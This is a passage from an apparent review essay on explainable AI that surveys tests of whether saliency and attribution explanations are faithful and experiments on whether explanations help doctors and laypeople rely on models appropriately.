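Both proposals let subject experts influence how the model develops. They disagree about whether a doctor should judge an account of what happened inside the model or only the model's outputs. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a doctor who approves an unfaithful explanation produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". Barez thinks a faithful explanation helps doctors notice faults that don't show in the output, such as when a sensible recommendation depends partly on hair colour.

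Neither paper reports an experiment that could decide between the two proposals, but researchers could run one by planting known faults in a medical model and having two groups of doctors review the same cases. One group would see the outputs and the model's test record, and the other would also see explanations. Barez proposes a similar comparison, which counts both the errors experts catch and the correct answers they wrongly reject. If explanations helped doctors catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers, the result would favour Barez's proposal. If explanations made no difference, or led doctors to accept more errors, doctors' time would be better spent on certification.

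A separate comparison would test whether explanations help developers repair a model. One team would know only which cases the model got wrong and would retrain it on them. The other would use an explanation to choose a targeted edit. If retraining removed the fault just as reliably and with no more side effects, the explanation would have contributed nothing to the repair, even if it was faithful.

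Systems already in use would also provide evidence about certification. If certified systems rarely failed in ways that the tests had missed, most users could do without explanations. The case for examining a system's internals would be strongest if, after a system failed, investigators could find the fault in the original version's activations without already knowing what went wrong.

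## Do explanations describe what the model really does?

Barez's plan for correcting a medical model works only if the explanation a doctor objects to is faithful, and Afroogh and colleagues doubt that explanations of large networks are. Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers don't know which pixels a network relied on, so they have nothing to check a heat map against. They have developed indirect tests, mostly for feature attribution, but these are not yet routine. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of the 34 respondents had run some kind of sanity check on their explanations and 12 had used a numerical measure.

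### Deleting what an explanation highlights

The most common test deletes the parts of an input that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. If a heat map marks the pixels the network relied on, deleting them should lower the score faster than deleting random pixels.

However, testers have to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the network was not trained on images with grey holes in them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50, a standard image network that classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs with the same share of pixels missing, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information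 was still in the pictures, so the original network had failed largely because they were unlike its training images. A steep fall in accuracy in a deletion test is therefore weak evidence that a map marked the right pixels.

Recent papers have found more ways the deletion test can mislead. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value that replaced the deleted inputs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports that the result also depends on the size of the deleted pieces and on whether testers track the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the true diagnosis. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests on language models may penalise some methods unfairly, because the amount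 of information removed varies with each method's scores, and proposes correcting for the expected loss.

### Retraining without the highlighted parts

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, then train a new network and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, low accuracy probably means that the deleted pixels held important information.

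On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than deleting random pixels, and usually did worse. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy maps of each image, did far better than random deletion.

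Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of ROAR. The retrained network is not the one that the map was meant to explain, and features can duplicate each other. If an X-ray has the same letter in two corners and the original network used only one, deleting that letter leaves the other for the new network to learn from. The new network then stays accurate, so a correct map gets a bad score.

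The shape of the deleted area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) demonstrated this with photographs of birds in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when a random half of the pixels had been deleted, but 28.2% accurate when the deleted pixels formed one random rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion used any information about a model. Neighbouring pixels are alike, so a network can compensate for scattered gaps, but not for a rectangle that removes the bird's head.

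Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the network, but it makes the deleted pixels clump together. In the 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues report that one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later test designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems, in 78 of 81. A method can therefore rank higher without becoming more faithful. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so their poor results may be partly due to clumped deletions scoring better on these tests.

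### Randomising the model

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

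When the weights were randomised, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Someone judging that map by eye could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation, even though randomisation had destroyed what the network had learned.

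The main effect of this result was that researchers stopped treating a sensible-looking map as evidence of faithfulness. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A method that used the weights to pick meaningless pixels would pass, because its maps would change with the weights.

Failing the check is not conclusive either. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, maps of very different networks may all highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

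### Planting a known fault

Researchers can partly know what a model relies on if they build a fault into it themselves. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour for each class, to a share of the training images. It trains a separate classifier at each share from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. As the share rises, the classifiers lose more accuracy without the block, which shows that they depend on it more. A faithful explanation method should therefore give less credit to the real content of the images as the share rises.

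However, a block of solid colour in a fixed place is easy to highlight. A method that detects it might still miss a shortcut such as the sharpness of a whole X-ray. Planted faults can therefore show that a method is bad more reliably than they can show that it is good.

An explanation can also mislead because someone wants to hide how the model decides. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely on race, yet LIME and SHAP explanations of them looked innocuous. In a 2023 talk that Jessica reported on a statistics blog, the theorist Ulrike Luxburg argued that guarantees of good explanations are of little use when the company providing them has a reason to conceal how it decides. The company can choose among many methods and settings, and some of them will produce an explanation that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what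 matters. This is a problem for the EU court's requirement that explanations describe the procedure "actually applied". A regulator who suspects discrimination should examine the decisions as well as the company's explanations.

### Two loan models with the same explanation

Even an honest and exact attribution can fail to describe how a model behaves. The two invented loan models from earlier are an example. Only model A gives a bonus for having both features:

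| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High income only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Low debt only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Shapley value of high income* | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| *Shapley value of low debt* | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An applicant with both features gets the same score and the same explanation from either model. If the applicant then loses the high income, the score falls to 0.30 in model A and 0.45 in model B. A lender that approves anyone above 0.40 would refuse the applicant under model A but approve them under model B, and nobody could predict this difference from the Shapley values.

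A measure called infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes from earlier work by Yeh and colleagues, can tell the two cases apart:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

*I* is a change to the input *x*, such as removing a feature. Multiplying the attribution scores *φ* by *I* gives the fall in the model's score *s* that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

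For model B, the Shapley values predict exactly how much the output falls when either feature is removed alone, so infidelity is zero. For model A, the same values predict falls of 0.45 and 0.25, but the real falls are 0.60 and 0.40. Each prediction is off by 0.15, which gives an infidelity of 0.0225. The same explanation is therefore faithful to model B but not to model A. But if the tester only removes both features together, the predicted fall of 0.70 is correct for both models, so both have an infidelity of zero.

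No pair of scores can predict all three removals for model A, because the scores would have to be 0.60 and 0.40 and also add up to 0.70.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

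Suppose someone wants to use these scores to decide whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's chances. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising a model in which the chances go up, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising one in which they go down, each for the worst possible model. Whatever rule the person uses to read the scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

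Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "up" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than such guesses.

A model that uses only income shows why. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 0.5, and the average score in the data is also 0.5. SHAP gives income a value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the model uses nothing else. The value would still be zero whether the score was rising, falling or flat around £40,000, as long as the average stayed at 0.5. That average includes the model's scores at incomes far from the applicant's, so the attribution depends on them too, and a flexible model can give almost any scores there.

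The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour common attribution methods recover correctly. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attribution misleads people in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed much. Then they tried to predict both results from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are less informative because the researchers treated single pixels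 as features, and people rarely need to know about one pixel.

Their alternative is to run the model on altered inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on X-rays. If the output can change only gradually, their formula predicts how many runs are needed. Five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. If ten features may change together, the same test needs about 20,000 runs. Direct testing therefore works well for checking a specific suspicion, but a broad search takes many more runs.

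*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment on language models. It used SHAP to score 116 sparse autoencoder features and checked the scores by steering. With a linear probe, SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of 0.256 with their measured effects. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights reached 0.410. In this test, SHAP was therefore modestly informative about which features mattered but didn't show the direction of their effects. Its importance scores matched the measured effects better when the researchers steered only the last token, which the scores described, than when they steered every token.

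### Highlighted but unrelated to the answer

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, which holds even if an attribution correctly reports what the model computes. Suppose that a disease raises blood pressure, that blood pressure also rises with age, and that the disease is equally common at all ages. A good model will subtract the normal pressure for the patient's age. A reading of 150 where 130 is normal and a reading of 140 where 120 is normal are both 20 above normal, so they indicate the same risk. Age alone does not help predict the disease, but the model needs it to calculate how far a reading is above normal.

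Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In the simplest case, one feature is *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂, where *y* is the answer and *x*₂ is unrelated to it. The best model computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, which equals *y*. It gives both features a weight of 1, although *x*₂ alone is useless for predicting *y*.

Haufe and colleagues list the methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals. Deletion tests don't reveal the problem, because removing age does make the predictions worse. Readable models have the same problem. A doctor who sees a line for age in a points table may conclude that age is a risk factor, even though that line only corrects another line.

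Whether this is a failure of faithfulness depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer deciding which inputs to drop needs to know that the model uses age, but the same information would mislead a scientist looking for causes of the disease. An auditor who finds a high score for gender in a hiring model might also be misled, since the model could be favouring men or removing the effect of gender from another feature. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the auditor can only tell them apart by knowing how the data arose.

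One remedy, called Pattern, relates a linear model to each feature separately. It gives *x*₂ a score of zero in the example above, and recent versions extend it to nonlinear models. It is unclear how often suppressors distort real explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations, but says its practical extent is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

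### Whether disagreeing methods can all be right

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

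Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored large segments or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same segments and shared 95% of their top ones. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

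Defenders of attribution reply that the methods measure different things. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. In model A, for example, LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood estimates the effect of losing one advantage alone, while Shapley values divide the total gain from having both, so either method's numbers would be wrong if read as the other's. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to how a method fills in missing features and how it handles their joint effects. It looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree.

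Several explanation methods can agree and still misdescribe the model, because they can share the same mistake. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) therefore propose counting agreement between methods as evidence only after checking that each method gives consistent explanations in closely related cases.

The defenders' reply is sound, but it means that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without saying which question the explanation answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness. One requires only that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Shapley values meet that definition automatically, for both model A and model B.

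Users rarely choose an explanation method by the question it answers. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it. When they described how they settle such conflicts in their own work, 86% of their answers either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or indicated that they didn't know.

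## Do explanations help people know when to trust a model?

A main hope for explanations, at DARPA and since, has been that they will help users trust a model only when they should. Researchers have questioned the reasoning behind this hope and tested it in experiments.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as a belief that a model will keep to a particular "contract", such as diagnosing accurately or not discriminating by race. Trusting a model also means accepting the risk of harm if it breaks the contract. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Because trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness is a property of the model, either can exist without the other. Reliance means acting on the model's output. A doctor may rely on a model without trusting it, for example because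 the hospital leaves no time to check.

Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. This trust is unwarranted, because the doctor would trust the tool just as much if its model got worse. It will still often turn out to be right, since companies with large budgets tend to make both good screens and good models. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The more people's trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. The task has to involve a real risk, because people who lose nothing by a wrong answer have no need to trust the model.

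To trust a model to be correct, users need to know when it is correct, not just how often. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time. An explanation then reveals that the model does better for some groups of applicants than for others, so a loan officer knows which scores to use even though the model itself has not improved.

### Why explanations alone may not be enough

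Jacovi and colleagues think explanations can support warranted trust, but that explaining a model does not create such trust by itself. The case for this view has four premises:

1. Trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.
2. An explanation can produce warranted trust only if readers understand how the model really reasons and can tell whether that reasoning is sound.
3. Many explanations are unfaithful or hard to follow, and many readers lack the knowledge to judge them.
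4. Explanations make these readers trust the model more anyway.

If all four are true, much of the trust that explanations create would exist even if the model were bad.

The first premise is a definition. Jacovi and colleagues support the second with the example of a small decision tree for a task that requires expert knowledge. A layperson can follow every branch without knowing whether the tree is right. But readers don't always need to understand everything. A patient may reasonably trust a doctor who cites respected studies, as long as the patient knows that the studies are respected and support the doctor's claim. The tests of faithfulness already support part of the third premise. The fourth is a claim about how people behave, which only experiments can settle.

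Under this argument, a doctor's trust could still be warranted if the doctor reads a faithful points table and knows enough medicine to judge it. Such a doctor would have distrusted a worse table.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, set a stricter condition. They define trust in a model as relying on it with little or no monitoring. An explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the model is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor the model less. They doubt that explanations do either for a model's users. A heat map doesn't measure how often a model is right, though developers can find that out by testing. A doctor who studies a heat map before accepting a diagnosis is also monitoring the model more.

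They think explanations are more likely to help patients trust a doctor who uses AI. In their example, a dermatologist and a model disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The model is more accurate on average, so overruling it is risky. But a heat map shows that the pixels that most influenced the model's answer are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist rejects the answer. The explanation makes the dermatologist and the model more reliable together, even though the model itself hasn't improved. Patients can then trust medical AI partly because they trust doctors not to rely on it completely.

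Ferrario and Loi also consider the objection that a patient might trust a model more after hearing that its developers used explanation methods to find and remove errors. They reply that once the developers have improved the model, only its improved reliability justifies trust, and ordinary tests can establish that reliability.

Part of their conclusion follows from defining trust in a model as not checking it, since a tool for checking the model can hardly foster that kind of trust. Their claim about doctors does not depend on this definition. If that claim is right, doctors who see heat maps should catch more of a model's errors.

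### More acceptance without better decisions

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users see each answer and either accept it or give the opposite one. These invented figures show what could happen when the model starts explaining its answers:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
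| Total accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, users accept 92 answers instead of 80, but they still make 80 correct decisions, the same number as the model would make alone. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that users accept, rises from 50% to 80%. A company that measured only acceptance would call the explanations a success. Explanations improve the final decisions only if they increase the number of right answers accepted by more than the number of wrong ones, and here both rise by six. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the users are worse off.

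Many experiments measure reliance only by how often people agree with the model. This also overstates reliance, because some people would have given the same answer without the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's answers before and after they see the model's, and counts overreliance only when someone switches from the right answer to the model's wrong one.

### Accurate explanations that did not help

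Readable models solve the problem of unfaithful explanations, but that is not the only problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a readable model in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that added up amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Some of those who had the model's help saw its formula, while others saw only the result. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

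People who saw the two-feature formula understood it well enough to guess the model's predictions better than anyone else. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model's estimates were more accurate than their own. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who saw the formula corrected this estimate less than people who did not.

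A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. Two further experiments suggest that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment itself. When people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those who were then shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms at once. Still, the formula was a completely faithful explanation, because it was the model itself, and it did not help people notice when the model was wrong.

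Other studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than when a person made the final decision with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people helped by the AI were 74.6% accurate, and the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise its errors.

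Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school entrance exam. After screening, about 100 people took part in each version of each task, and they earned more for correct answers.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not significantly change their accuracy (88%). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

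On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that explained the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. As they had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often in these cases. But people's final accuracy did not significantly improve, possibly because those who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves.

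### Explanations that should have raised doubts

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. For small copying jobs, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher gave only the uninformative reason of having to make copies, 93% agreed.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations lead people to trust software. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, using an app that recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad. Four of ten chose it when the app gave details about calories and its own certainty. Four of ten also chose it when the app gave empty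 explanations, such as that it needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The two groups that saw explanations reported similar levels of trust.

This is weak evidence because the groups were small. The "empty" explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and some people chose the salad for that reason. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found a different effect when people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions.

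Whether explanations make sense to people also affects how accurate they think a system is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier and then judge its accuracy. When its explanations made little sense to them, people significantly underestimated its accuracy, however accurate it was. A good model can therefore lose trust it deserves if its explanations look odd, even if they are faithful.

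Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice when a heat map revealed a serious fault in a model. According to The Hospitalist, they gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers also showed 226 randomly chosen clinicians heat maps that explained the predictions.

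| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI, no explanations | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard AI with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI, no explanations | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The biased model alone lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, so the explanations did not cause the loss. They may have reduced it by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the study provides no good evidence of one.

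The heat maps highlighted irrelevant cues, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice this bias and stop relying on the model. Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist does that, but most of these clinicians apparently did not. Much of their trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' terms, because they kept following the model when it got worse. However, this was an online survey of fairly young clinicians, who might be more careful with real patients.

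### Written explanations from language models

Language models usually give supporting details with an answer, even when nobody asks for them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of explanations on 308 American adults. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional language model, whose answers were wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

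| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy over the model's right and wrong answers. Without sources, explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy still rose a little, because agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than five for wrong ones. Sources alone worked better, increasing agreement with right answers and cutting agreement with wrong answers by ten points, even though participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer when it conflicted with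 a source.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask a follow-up question. The share who would have asked one fell from 71% to 28% when the answer was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Ferrario and Loi associate this kind of fall in monitoring with trust, but here it was not justified, because it was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

Some explanations helped people notice errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none.

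The exact figures depend on the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the model's wrong answers looked more plausible than its right ones. The explanations also came from 2024 systems, and newer models' explanations may contain fewer obvious contradictions.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

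$$p\,L>c$$

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking, assuming that a check always finds the error. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a mistake costs £10, and checking takes £3 worth of time. Checking then saves £2 on average, so it makes sense to accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation cuts the cost of checking to £1, it makes sense to check.

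For example, an AI might report that 8,633 is not a prime number. Someone checking this by hand might have to divide it by up to 24 primes. If the AI adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication, which would also expose a false explanation.

Most explanations in the experiments did not make checking this easy. People still have to read the rest of a beer review when some of its words are highlighted, and a heat map doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier studies found no benefit because the explanations did not reduce the effort of engaging with the task. The links and contradictions in the study by Kim and colleagues did make checking easier.

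The formula also suggests how an explanation can increase overreliance. If a fluent explanation convinces people that *p* is small, they will see less reason to check the answer. Some answers are also hard to check, however well a model explains them. For example, a loan officer can verify an applicant's income today but will not know for years whether the applicant will repay.

### Showing evidence for and against

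In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that decision-support systems should often stop making recommendations and offer "hypothesis-driven" support instead. The person chooses possible answers, and the system presents evidence for and against each one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that supports doctors in this way when they diagnose skin lesions from photographs.

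The tool uses a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a piece of evidence *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}$$

The fraction is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 15% of other lesions. The ratio is 4, so an irregular border has a weight of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of melanoma. If 20% of melanomas and 80% of other lesions have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of −1.39. A lesion with both features gives the doctor equally strong evidence for and against melanoma. A system that displayed only a recommendation and the reasons for it might hide this conflict.

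Studies of this approach have produced conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that it led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either recommendations or explanations without recommendations, though people were slightly more likely to disregard good evidence from the AI than when the AI made recommendations. But in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. This may be partly because weighing evidence for several hypotheses takes more effort than accepting one recommendation.

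Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions. The approach also still requires trust, because a doctor who weighs the evidence relies on the model to present it correctly.

### Other grounds for trust

People can also trust a model because of how it performs. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust and list three sources: expert opinion, results on test cases, and results in actual use. Experts might give their opinion by issuing certificates of the kind Afroogh and colleagues propose. Extrinsic trust is warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy, so that a bad model could not pass it. The test cases have to resemble the cases the model will be used on, and each contract needs its own test. For instance, high overall accuracy doesn't show that a model treats people of different races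 equally.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe both affect their trust, and that the effect of the stated accuracy can depend on what they observe. But a short track record gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 randomly chosen cases right, its true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

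A track record is more useful if it is broken down by kind of case. Suppose the model that got 80 of 100 cases right was right about 66 of 70 adults but only 14 of 30 children. A doctor who is right about 70% of the children could follow the model for adults and ignore it for children, and would expect to get 66 + 21 = 87 cases right, seven more than by always following the model. An explanation might help developers discover that the model has trouble with children, but the doctor only needs a table of results to decide when to follow it.

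Tests before release can't show how a model will perform when the patients, the equipment or the model itself later change, so someone has to keep monitoring it. This is a problem for the idea that trusting a model means monitoring it less. If everyone at a hospital stopped checking a model because it had done well so far, nobody would notice if it got worse. Their trust would no longer fall with its reliability, and so would no longer be warranted. One solution is for specialists to review a random 50 cases a month, so that other doctors don't have to check every answer. If the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, the reviewers would find about 15 errors a month instead of five.

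Users also have more reason to trust a model if its developers show that they fix the faults people report. Suppose a radiologist reports that a model mistakes pacemakers for signs of disease. The radiologist has no reason to trust the model with the next patient who has a pacemaker until the developers show that a new version reads other X-rays with pacemakers correctly, without new side effects.

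## Does retraining on explanations correct a model?

If a radiologist reports that a model mistakes pacemakers for disease, its developers still have to find out which cue misleads the model and stop the model from using it. Explanations could help them find the cue. Developers could also use explanations in training, by penalising the model whenever its explanation highlights the wrong thing.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

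In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether feature attribution heat maps revealed them. To create a shortcut, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the heat maps highlighted them. The maps did not reveal wrong labels. When 10% of the training pictures were mislabelled, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label.

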